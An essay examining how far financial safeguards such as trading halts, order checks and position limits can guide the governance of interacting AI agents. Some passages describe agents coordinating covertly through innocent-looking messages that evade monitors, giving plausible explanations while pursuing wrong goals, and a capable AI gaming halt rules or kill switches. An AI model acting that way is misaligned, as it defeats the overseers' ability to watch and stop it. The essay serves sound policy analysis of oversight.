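# Where finance misleads as a model of multi-agent AI deployment

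## Finance as a preview of multi-agent AI, and what its safeguards require

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Its principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that is responsible for it. Agents with different principals are starting to deal with one another, and a group of them can fail even when each one works as its principal intended. Researchers looking for a precedent often turn to financial markets, where rival firms' trading programs have reacted to one another's orders for decades.

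In financial markets, exchanges, clearinghouses, regulators and central banks do much to keep automated trading safe. An open agent ecosystem, in which agents with different owners interact over public infrastructure without shared rules or a governing body, has almost no such institutions. How far finance can serve as a guide to multi-agent AI therefore depends on what each of its safeguards needs to work.

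### Why finance, and who makes the comparison

Trading firms compete, so they don't design their programs to work together. The programs act faster than any person can follow. Because exchanges log orders and trades, investigators can reconstruct a market disruption in fine detail.

AI agents have left no comparable record. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe data on real agent failures as scarce. Public incident databases include only harms that have become public, and companies worried about their reputation have little reason to publicise what they catch internally. The researchers also consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connect their agents to one another on purpose. Anyone who wants a long record of harmful interactions between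 automated systems therefore has to look to another field, such as finance.

The flash crash of May 2010, which briefly wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US shares, appears in nearly all of this writing. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, already used it as the example of what can go wrong between automated systems. None of the company papers the review collected fell mainly under multi-agent safety. That count understates the companies' interest, since Google DeepMind, for one, had a team working on game theory and multi-agent research.

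Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) made much more of the comparison in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation. Drawing on the crash, they argued that competition pushes firms towards trading programs that act much faster than the people who oversee them, leaving little time to step in when something goes wrong. They expect more instability of this kind in systems with more fast-moving agents. They also noted that trading programs can destabilise a market by all selling at once, because they read the same signals and follow similar strategies. This problem could be worse for AI, because behaviour could be much more synchronised if a handful of models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

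In their survey, Hammond and colleagues also draw remedies from finance. They suggest that regulators of safety-critical systems could enforce pauses when behaviour crosses a threshold, as happened in the flash crash, require a return to earlier strategies, or limit how many agents interact. But they caution that agents, especially open-source ones, may be hard to govern once released, and that the people and infrastructure behind them are spread across many jurisdictions.

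In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) start from the claim that security in multi-agent systems is non-compositional, meaning that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. They include markets, along with social media, among the shared environments that agents could covertly manipulate. They deliberately study threats that few people have yet observed, which is another reason to learn from a field with a longer history, such as finance.

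Popular writing also treats finance as a preview of multi-agent AI. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, opens with a fictional disaster in July 2028. A bug at an internet provider triggers agents that automatically rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other cloud firms treat the rush as a possible cyberattack and throttle traffic, and agents at the power companies impose blackouts. The essay likens this to a flash crash in every networked system at once. In the story, someone eventually closes the stock markets, but the other systems have no comparable switch, and IT teams restore order there only through an enormous effort. The technology publisher O'Reilly has published a more optimistic piece, which draws lessons from the computerisation of Wall Street for companies that hope to do well out of AI.

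### What markets have

Seven features of finance bear on the comparison.

- A central exchange brings the orders of buyers and sellers together in one venue and records each trade.
- A clearinghouse becomes buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer, and so bears the loss if one of them defaults.
- Registration means that the exchange and its regulator know which firms are trading and can expel them.
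- Position limits cap how much of one contract a single owner may hold across all accounts.
- Circuit breakers automatically slow or halt trading when a measured quantity, usually a price, crosses a threshold.
- Profit gives traders one measurable objective.
- A lender of last resort, usually a central bank, lends to solvent firms when nobody else will.

These features depend on one another. Position limits cap what one owner may hold, so they need registration to prevent owners from evading the cap by opening accounts under invented names. A circuit breaker needs an agreed quantity to trigger it and a venue with the power to stop everyone from trading. A clearinghouse must price its members' holdings before it can decide how much collateral to demand.

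Markets also put checks between a trading program and the exchange, so being useful is not enough to get a program into the market. The Substack essay *Useful Is Not Governable* takes its main lesson from Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million to defective trading software in 2012. The essay lists several such checks, namely limits on order size, credit and positions, as well as capital thresholds and a test for duplicate orders. By contrast, almost anyone can deploy an agent on the open web.

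### Three tiers of governance

Whether anyone can impose such checks on AI agents depends on who governs them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. For example, a company may run an IT help desk with agents that sort staff requests and reset passwords, and it can inspect, change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but accept common rules, which they either negotiate among themselves or take from a platform. Retailers' pricing agents that compete on one online marketplace are an example. Under open governance, agents have no common rules to rely on. A personal assistant agent that checks its user in for a flight, for instance, deals with whatever customer-service system it meets.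 Its owner cannot assume that the other side is honest, or even know whether it is a person or another agent.

A company can change tier without noticing. For example, a customer-service agent designed to talk to people starts dealing with an unknown agent the first time a customer sends one instead.

In this scheme, a stock exchange is a federated system because its participants are rivals and one operator sets the terms on which they take part. This helps explain which of its safeguards carry over to AI agents. For the federated tier, Reid and colleagues propose monitoring the whole population of agents and triggering pauses or rate limits when too many act in unison, which they compare to stock market circuit breakers. The operator of the shared infrastructure would run these safeguards. At the open tier, the circuit breaker is only a set of limits that each organisation places on how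 fast its own agents act, how many resources they consume and how often they call tools. No one can use these limits to halt all the agents at once, as an exchange can halt all its traders. Researchers have also proposed population-wide monitoring for open environments, but the infrastructure to run it does not yet exist.

The open tier has a few central control points, meaning institutions that activity must pass through and that can therefore observe, limit or stop it. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides of a card payment recognise that an agent made the purchase. It covers only the payment, not the messages the agent sent or the code it ran before checkout.

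### The case against the analogy

Some of the difficulty would remain even if every agent had a governor. A trading program can take only a few kinds of action, nearly all of which involve placing or withdrawing orders and tracking what the firm holds. A single AI agent might write software, search a company's files and email its customers in the same day. *Useful Is Not Governable* points out that a position limit therefore has a clear meaning in trading, while its equivalent for an agent depends on the job and might be a cap on messages, spending, access to sensitive data or irreversible actions.

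Agents are also harder to assess than trading programs. An observer can usually establish what a trading program bought, at what price and whether it stayed within its limits. An agent can use every tool correctly while pursuing the wrong goal, and then give a plausible explanation for what it did. Its behaviour can also change when a vendor updates the underlying model or somebody connects a new tool, so a system approved in March may behave differently by June. Markets change too, but their rules, instruments and types of data recur.

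The hardest objection to answer is that some harms have no price. Trading failures quickly show up as lost money. A biased hiring screen or a misleading medical summary harms scattered people slowly, and no market price records the damage, so there is no signal to trigger a circuit breaker.

Finance has a common unit of measurement, which makes control possible, but this advantage is easy to exaggerate because someone still has to exercise that control. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, collapsed in 1998, and Archegos, an investment firm, collapsed in 2021, even though prices and reports were plentiful. Archegos's trading partners had documents that showed unusual exposure and still failed to contain the risk in time.

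The essay accepts the objection about unpriced harm but replies that finance was always meant as "a discipline of questions", not a template. The questions cover what the system can do, where its hard limits are, who owns those limits, what the logs record, and what happens when something goes wrong. Sometimes the answers will point to a financial device such as a halt, and sometimes to a way of reversing actions, narrower permissions, or a decision not to deploy.

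This reply is persuasive for a company that runs its own agents. It is less complete for an open ecosystem, because the essay's examples (a research assistant, a coding agent, a procurement agent) all have an organisation in charge of them. "Who owns the limits?" is a useful question to ask a firm, but for thousands of unrelated agents on the public internet the answer may be "nobody", which would leave no one to apply the discipline.

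### Four questions for a whole ecosystem

The questions worth carrying over from finance therefore concern the system as a whole: who can see the activity, what common unit measures it, who may halt or exclude a participant, and who pays for losses. Each of the seven features helps answer at least one of these questions, and a safeguard that works in finance probably provides good answers to several.

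Visibility is already a problem at the federated tier, where each organisation can log what its own agents do but none may be able to see the pattern across organisations. Shared records would help, though perhaps less than the experience of finance suggests. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents could coordinate through messages that look innocent even to an observer who sees every one. If they are right, even a complete log of communications might not reveal the coordination.

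Markets measure activity in money and contracts. Reid and colleagues propose limiting agents by their actions, resources and tool calls, but they concede that setting the thresholds is not trivial. A limit on tool calls would count a thousand calls made for research the same as a thousand attempts to break into a server.

An exchange can suspend a member, but in open environments Reid and colleagues find an "absence of convening authority": no central party has the standing to issue identities to all agents or enforce a shutdown across them, and an agent that has cheated one counterpart can approach the next under a new name. An agent's owner may also struggle to stop it, since a real shutdown requires knowing where it is running, which credentials it holds and which of its actions are already under way.

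Finance arranges in advance who will absorb a loss, through collateral, clearinghouses and, in extreme cases, central banks. When AI agents cause a loss, it is largely left to the courts to decide who bears it, and Hammond and colleagues see two obstacles to this. First, the law may hold neither the developer nor the user of an agent liable if neither intended the harm or reasonably should have expected it, and there is little case law on what they should expect. Second, when several agents contributed to the harm, a court must also divide the responsibility. Joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole sum from any one responsible party, could deal with the second obstacle if the court can first establish who the responsible parties are.

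## The flash crash of May 2010: trading halts and central exchanges

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which ran the main US market in share-index futures, stopped trading for five seconds, and prices there began to recover. Shares traded on many exchanges, which slowed or halted trading under different rules. Some shares kept falling after futures prices had started to rise, in a few cases to a single cent.

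### The five-second pause

The official account of the crash is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. It concentrates on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled investors. By 2:30 p.m., the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The post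 also reproduces the regulators' summary.

The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had mixed manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. Over the same few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume. The mutual fund company's program sold faster because volume had risen. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells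 900 in the next. If traders raise that volume to 20,000 by passing contracts among themselves, it sells 1,800, even though no new buyers have arrived.

The E-Mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Then, in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Waiting buy orders dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price fell another 1.7%, to 1056, its low for the day.

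At 2:45:28 a CME safeguard called Stop Logic paused the market. It guards against a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. One sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). In testimony that month, CME Group, the exchange's owner, said the market reopened with buyers offering 1056.50 and climbed to 1097 within three minutes.

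It is harder to establish how much the pause contributed to the recovery. In slides for a joint meeting in May, the SEC and CFTC (2010) dated the start of the rebound to the pause. CME Group (2010) argued that the pause gave traders a chance to supply the missing orders, though the company had an interest in defending its own safeguard. We can't observe what would have happened without the pause. But the end of the big sale cannot explain the recovery, because the mutual fund company had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and its program sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, while prices were rising fast. Other sellers had eased off and buyers had come back.

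A five-second pause is hardly long enough for a person to work out what has happened, so the first new orders probably came from programs. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a joint advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause worked well that day but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

### Different rules for shares

Traders who bought cheap E-Minis and sold the matching shares spread the fall to the stock market. The worst trouble in stocks came after the futures had started to recover.

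At about 2:45 many market makers' trading systems paused automatically. Market makers are firms that stand ready both to buy and to sell, so that other investors have someone to trade with. Each firm had set its own limits for triggering a pause, so that its staff could check what was going on before they resumed trading. Staff asked whether the price data were wrong, whether their computers could handle the volume, and whether exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave the firm with half of a hedged position. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew from the market.

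Each of these decisions may have been sensible for the firm that made it, but together they took away the buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at stub quotes, which are placeholder prices far from the market that market makers post to meet their duty to quote without intending to trade. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98% of the shares traded changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, and many of these came from ordinary investors. After the close, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel all of the trades that were at least 60% away.

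The exchanges' safeguards differed. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a single share when its price moved sharply, through "liquidity replenishment points", while other venues could go on trading the same share. When the regulators published their preliminary findings in May, SEC chairman Mary Schapiro blamed "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" for making the disruption worse, as Euromoney's *FX comment* reported. The SEC and CFTC's slides also list "declarations of self help", a procedure that some exchanges used during the crash to bypass others that seemed to have technical trouble.

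In open environments, as Reid and colleagues describe, each organisation can limit only its own AI agents. The closest financial parallel to these limits is the market makers' private pauses. Such limits protect the organisation that sets them, but not necessarily anyone who depends on it. Suppose several delivery companies use agents to accept jobs, and each company sets its agents to stop when they receive strange data. One faulty map update could then stop them all on the same morning, leaving shops without deliveries even though every company had acted cautiously.

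### One rule for every exchange

The SEC's first remedy, in June 2010, was a common trading halt for individual shares. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. The SEC approved the rule for twelve named exchanges in a single order, published in the Federal Register as *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Trading Pauses* (2010).

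This rule took effect only after the price had moved 10%, so a single mistaken trade could go through and then halt trading in that share. Limit Up-Limit Down, which the exchanges began to phase in during April 2013, instead blocks trades outside a moving price band. For most large companies' shares, the band during most of the day runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price of trades over the previous five minutes.

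For example, a share with a reference price of $40 has a band from $38 to $42. On 6 May an order to sell at any price might have traded against a stub quote at one cent, but under the newer rule no exchange may complete the trade below $38. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $38, buyers have 15 seconds to take up the offers at that price. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which all other exchanges must observe.

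The band also follows the market. If the share slips gradually and its five-minute average drops to $39.40, the band moves to between $37.43 and $41.37. Changes of less than 1% in the average don't move the band. A share can therefore lose a lot of value over a day without a pause in trading, if it falls slowly enough for buyers to keep up.

Regulators also tightened the market-wide trading halts. The old rule, adopted after the 1987 crash, required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and on 6 May the index stopped just short of that. Under the rules in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close and again at 13%, unless it is already late in the day. A 20% fall stops trading until the next day. The fall on 6 May would have crossed the first threshold. The new halts were first used in March 2020, when 7% falls stopped trading on four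 days.

All of these rules need a number that every exchange accepts. In the US, central processors collect quotes and trades from every exchange, combine them into one feed and work out the price bands. The rules also need an authority that can bind every exchange. If eleven exchanges halt trading and the twelfth doesn't, sellers can send their orders to the twelfth, where they may find even fewer buyers. The twelfth would have a reason to stay open, because it would collect the trading fees.

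### When a halt makes things worse

A trading halt gives buyers time to return, but it also blocks people who want to sell. If sellers can see a halt coming, they may try to sell before it starts.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) explains how this could happen even among rational investors. In its model, investors who are optimistic about a share borrow from pessimists to buy more of it. While the market is open, the optimists can keep their debts manageable by selling a little whenever the price drops. They can't sell during a halt, so bad news might leave them owing more than they own. They therefore have to sell shares to reduce their debts before the halt, and the only buyers are pessimists, who think the share is worth less.

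As a share's price approaches the threshold for a trading halt, the share becomes cheaper and more volatile than it would be without the halt rule, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. The mechanism depends on borrowing, so it should be weaker in a market where few people trade with borrowed money.

China's stock market seemed to show the magnet effect in January 2016. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the main index of large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the rule's first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Once trading resumed after the 15-minute halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop investors from selling until the next day, and they sold within minutes. The authorities suspended the rule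 on the evening of 7 January. Investors were also worried about the economy and a falling currency, so some of them would have sold anyway.

In the first half hour of trading on 24 August 2015, orders to trade at any price rose sixfold on the New York Stock Exchange while market makers pulled back, the exchange's Stacey Cunningham told an SEC committee, according to Markets Media's *Industry Seeks to Short Stop Orders*. Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading more than 1,000 times that day. Many of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares but hold a basket of other securities. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they could not do this safely when the fund or some of its holdings had stopped trading. Some funds fell by 20% or more, much further than the shares they held, and several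 paused again soon after they reopened.

The heavy selling came first, so the pauses were partly a symptom of it. But they also show what can go wrong when a rule treats linked securities separately. A fund could be paused whether or not its holdings were still trading. Exchanges later revised how trading restarts after a pause.

AI agents could also produce a magnet effect. Suppose a ticketing platform suspends all purchasing agents once their combined requests reach a certain number per minute. An agent that can see the count rising has good reason to buy before the suspension, and if thousands of agents rushed to do so, the suspension would come sooner. The operator could keep the count private, but agents that repeatedly use the platform might learn roughly where the limit is.

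### A surge across three platforms

In a market, a cascade shows up as a falling price. AI agents can cascade without moving any price. They can trigger one another by sending messages or changing records that other agents read, and they can react in the same way to the same event because they run on the same model.

The lack of a shared price among AI agents has one advantage. Everyone in a stock market watches the same prices, and a fall triggers stop-loss orders and leads lenders to ask for more collateral, which forces further sales. If one agent mishandles invoices, an agent elsewhere that books flights has no similar reason to change what it does. Failures among agents may therefore stay local more often than they do in finance.

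Shared models could weaken this protection, but it is uncertain how alike agents would be, and the evidence from trading is mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) cites work by Anand and colleagues (2025), who found that large language models coordinated less than simpler trading programs that learn by trial and error. The language models behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. This offers some reassurance that agents may not all act alike, but the unpredictability also makes it harder to choose a threshold in advance.

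The operator of a single platform can do much of what the CME did, because it sees all the traffic and can stop it. This becomes difficult when a surge spreads across several platforms.

In a hypothetical example, an airline's booking system fails if it receives more than 9,000 requests a minute. Agents reach it through three platforms, and each platform suspends requests to any one website when its own agents send more than 5,000 a minute. This limit prevents any one platform from overloading the airline alone. When a storm closes an airport, agents trying to rebook their users send 12,000 requests a minute, 4,000 through each platform. No platform reaches its limit, so none suspends requests, and the booking system fails.

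The three platforms could each lower their limit to 3,000, which would cap the total at 9,000. But on a day when only one platform was busy, it would suspend its agents at a third of what the airline can handle. And if a fourth platform opened with the same limit, the total could reach 12,000 again. A shared count avoids both problems because it would trigger a halt at 9,000 requests, however they were divided among the platforms.

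To keep a shared count, the platforms would need to agree on what counts as a request, whether a repeated attempt counts twice, and when each minute starts. They would have to report quickly and honestly. They would also need a rule for which platforms must suspend their agents, because if only one does, users can turn to the other two, much as investors can send orders to an exchange that stays open. Requests to a booking system are among the easier things to count. Agents could also copy a false claim from one another and spread it across the three platforms in different words, and there might then be no common quantity to add up.

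Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure. Without them, a suspended agent could come back through another platform. They also describe coordination gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. The lack of a halt across platforms looks like one of these gaps, because a platform that refused to join would win customers from those that had stopped. The twelfth exchange might stay open for the same reason.

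Shared halts would also pose a legal problem for AI platforms. An exchange halts trading under rules that its members have accepted and a regulator has approved. A platform that halted its customers' agents because a competitor had raised an alarm might have no such protection. Customers could claim compensation for missed deadlines, and competition authorities could object to rivals deciding together when to withhold a service. Records passed between platforms might also reveal customers' private business. A law could protect platforms that halt in good faith on a shared signal, but it would have to define the signal and specify who may issue it. For US shares, the exchanges and the SEC had settled both points before the first common halt took effect.

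### Kill switches

Financial regulators are now considering whether AI trading needs stronger versions of these halts. In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. She worried that this could change quickly, and that agents responding alike to the same triggers could make a stressed market more volatile. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to test which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

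Breeden said that this work "can also explore" whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Press reports made this sound firmer than it did in the speech, which committed the Bank to very little. CNA, a news outlet, listed such switches among measures under consideration, and Computer Weekly ran the headline *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden was more definite about human oversight, saying that relying on a person to check every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic.

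Brunnermeier is more sceptical of kill switches. In a paper he presented to central bankers at Jackson Hole in August 2026, he considers a future in which AI agents can predict people much better than people can predict them. He accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes, because they give people time to understand events and let slower traders step in. But he argues that a halt rule is "just another specification to game" for a capable AI trader. Such a trader might trigger a halt to lock out its rivals, or build a position in advance to profit when trading reopens.

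Brunnermeier thinks a kill switch that shut off AI trading altogether could do more damage. Many trades come in pairs, so that a gain on one offsets a loss on the other, and an abrupt stop could leave a firm with only half of a pair. It could also trigger demands for collateral, and it would remove most of the market's buyers and sellers, because programs already do most market making. Once people depend on AI trading, authorities might be unable to use the switch at all. He compares this with electronic payments, which cash could no longer replace if they were shut down.

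He calls his policy proposals speculative and deliberately focuses on extreme scenarios, so none of this is a forecast. Still, part of the argument has a precedent. When market makers' systems paused on 6 May, some firms fell back on manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their staff could follow only a fraction of the securities. The programs had been off for only a few minutes, and the people replacing them had less practice and could handle less trading.

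The objection about half-finished trades is stronger for AI agents. When an exchange halts, each order has either gone through or not, and traders can see which of their orders did. An agent might have cancelled its user's old flight but not yet booked the new one, or moved half of a company's customer records to another database. If an operator cut off thousands of agents mid-task, it could leave thousands of jobs half-finished, and somebody would have to find and repair each one.

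The CME's pause suggests a gentler method, since it stopped only trades and still let traders revise their orders. A platform could likewise let agents keep reading and planning while it held their payments, messages and file changes. It could also let an agent finish a step that would be dangerous to leave incomplete, but developers would have to mark such steps beforehand, and a badly behaved agent could abuse the exemption.

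Brunnermeier proposes dividing the market in advance. One venue would handle slow, simple orders, and another would handle fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI venue failed, regulators could switch it off and let essential trading move to the other. This would cost investors money in normal times, because each venue would have fewer buyers and sellers, but human traders would stay in practice and the threat to switch off AI trading would be more believable. An airline could similarly keep a staffed telephone line that AI agents cannot use. It would have to pay enough staff to handle the calls on the day the agents stop, even though those staff would be idle on most days.

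## Knight Capital, August 2012: order checks and position limits

Trading halts act on a whole market after prices have moved, but two other safeguards act earlier. Order checks block a broker's faulty orders before they reach an exchange, and position limits stop any one owner from holding too much of a contract. On 1 August 2012, the order checks failed at Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US shares, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

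### Forty-five minutes

The fault was in Knight's router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC traced the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The old code ran a feature called Power Peg, which originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped once the order was complete. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting function to another part of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

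In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its count no longer worked.

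The defective code turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks it did more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

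Knight could have caught the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to staff that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't look at them when they arrived. After the opening, technicians tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg started running on those too.

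### The checks that Knight lacked

An order can look normal and still be a mistake. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router sends ten orders for 100, an eleventh looks just like the first ten, and only a running total reveals the error. Knight checked orders as they came into the firm, but it had no adequate check on what the router sent out, such as a comparison of outgoing orders with incoming ones.

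Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but it had not connected the limit to the router, which kept sending orders after the account had passed it. The firm's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had gone through. It raised no automatic alarm and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

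Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake.

### The Market Access Rule

The law already required Knight to have such checks. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.

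These checks cover the broker's own trades and those that customers direct themselves under the broker's identification. The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", as Rashie (2026) notes in *Type-Checked Compliance*, so a broker can't just rely on a customer's promise to check its own orders. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

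In Knight's reviews, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2013 the firm agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013), but the rule had not led Knight to connect a $2 million limit to its router.

### How the CFTC limits positions

A broker can check every order it sends and still know nothing about its customer's accounts elsewhere, so a trader could pass the checks at three brokers while building up a dangerously large position across them. Position limits are meant to prevent this.

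The danger is greatest in futures contracts that end with the delivery of a physical commodity. If one trader holds most of the contracts for corn due in March, the people who have promised to deliver that corn may have to buy back their contracts at whatever price the trader asks. US law requires the CFTC to set position limits to prevent excessive speculation from causing sudden or unreasonable price changes. Federal limits now cover 25 commodity contracts, including corn, gold and crude oil, according to the agency's *Position Limits for Derivatives*.

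In the delivery month, the limit is at most 25% of the supply that the CFTC estimates is available to deliver. For corn it is 1,200 contracts of 5,000 bushels each, so one owner can hold claims on up to 6 million bushels. Nine agricultural contracts also have limits in other months, generally set at 10% of the first 50,000 contracts outstanding and 2.5% of the rest. In a market with 250,000 contracts outstanding, this formula gives a limit of 10,000 contracts. Businesses such as grain merchants can exceed the limits when they use futures to protect themselves against price changes in the physical goods they trade.

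The limits would be easy to evade if they applied to each account separately. Under the CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), a person must add up all the accounts whose trading they control, all those in which they own at least 10%, and the positions of anyone they have agreed to act with. For example, a firm might control one account with 700 corn contracts in the delivery month and own 40% of a fund that holds another 600. Each is within the limit, but the combined 1,300 contracts exceed it by 100. The rule has eight kinds of exemption, including one for companies that trade independently of their owner.

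Accounts with substantially identical trading strategies can also count together toward a position limit. But CFTC staff have relaxed this part of the rule so that it applies only when someone is wilfully evading the limits, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025). Position limits therefore offer little protection against many separate owners whose programs behave alike.

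Order checks need a unit to count, such as shares or dollars, and a point that every order must pass through. Position limits also need interchangeable contracts, so that holdings on different exchanges can be added together, and whoever enforces the limits must know who owns or controls each account.

### Limits on AI agents

Companies can put similar limits on their own AI agents, but each limit counts something different.

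| Limit | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Money spent per task or per day | Harm that costs nothing, such as deleting customer records |
| Call-rate limit | Calls to a tool or website per minute | The size of each call: one call could e-mail 40,000 people |
| Tool permissions | No quantity, only which tools the agent may use | Misuse of a permitted tool |
| Approval for irreversible acts | Individual acts of the listed kinds | Acts that nobody listed, or that a tired reviewer waves through |

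The company that deploys an agent can enforce all four on its own. The natural place to do so is the harness, the software that turns the model's decisions into actions, where Reid and colleagues also place approval checkpoints. Permissions can be graded. *Useful Is Not Governable* distinguishes what an agent may propose, what it may prepare, what it may do with approval and what it may never do. The essay also warns that agents tend to gain powers gradually, as someone adds a plug-in or automates the last click because the manual step is slow.

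Knight's experience suggests two rules for building these limits. First, a cap has to block the action. Once an agent has spent its daily budget of $500, its next payment should fail. A dashboard that only turns red at $500 would repeat Knight's mistake. Second, the count has to include actions under way. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that ignored orders still waiting to trade. Similarly, if a $500 spending cap counts only completed payments, an agent could start twenty $100 purchases at once and all of them would pass.

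Rashie proposes a stricter gate for agents in finance. Software would translate a firm's written policies into Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, and the gate would block any action it could not prove to be within the rules. This suits a policy such as "no trade above 10% of the day's available capital". It still depends on an accurate translation, which Rashie acknowledges an attacker might try to corrupt. It also depends on the policy itself, because a limit on the size of single trades would have let Knight's small orders through one at a time, as an ordinary check would.

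### One owner with many identities

Limits on each agent don't necessarily limit the agents' owner. If each identity can use up to L of a resource, an owner with k identities can use up to kL. A ticket website that allows four tickets per account will sell 200 to a buyer with 50 accounts.

If the website lowers its cap, the buyer can open more accounts. With a cap of L, a buyer who wants a total of T needs T/L identities, which cost cT/L if each costs c. Halving the cap doubles the cost, but that deters the buyer only if identities are already expensive. For AI agents, *Deliberative Curation* (2026) puts the cost of one more identity near zero, so a lower cap would mostly inconvenience honest users, who have only one account. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million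 agents.

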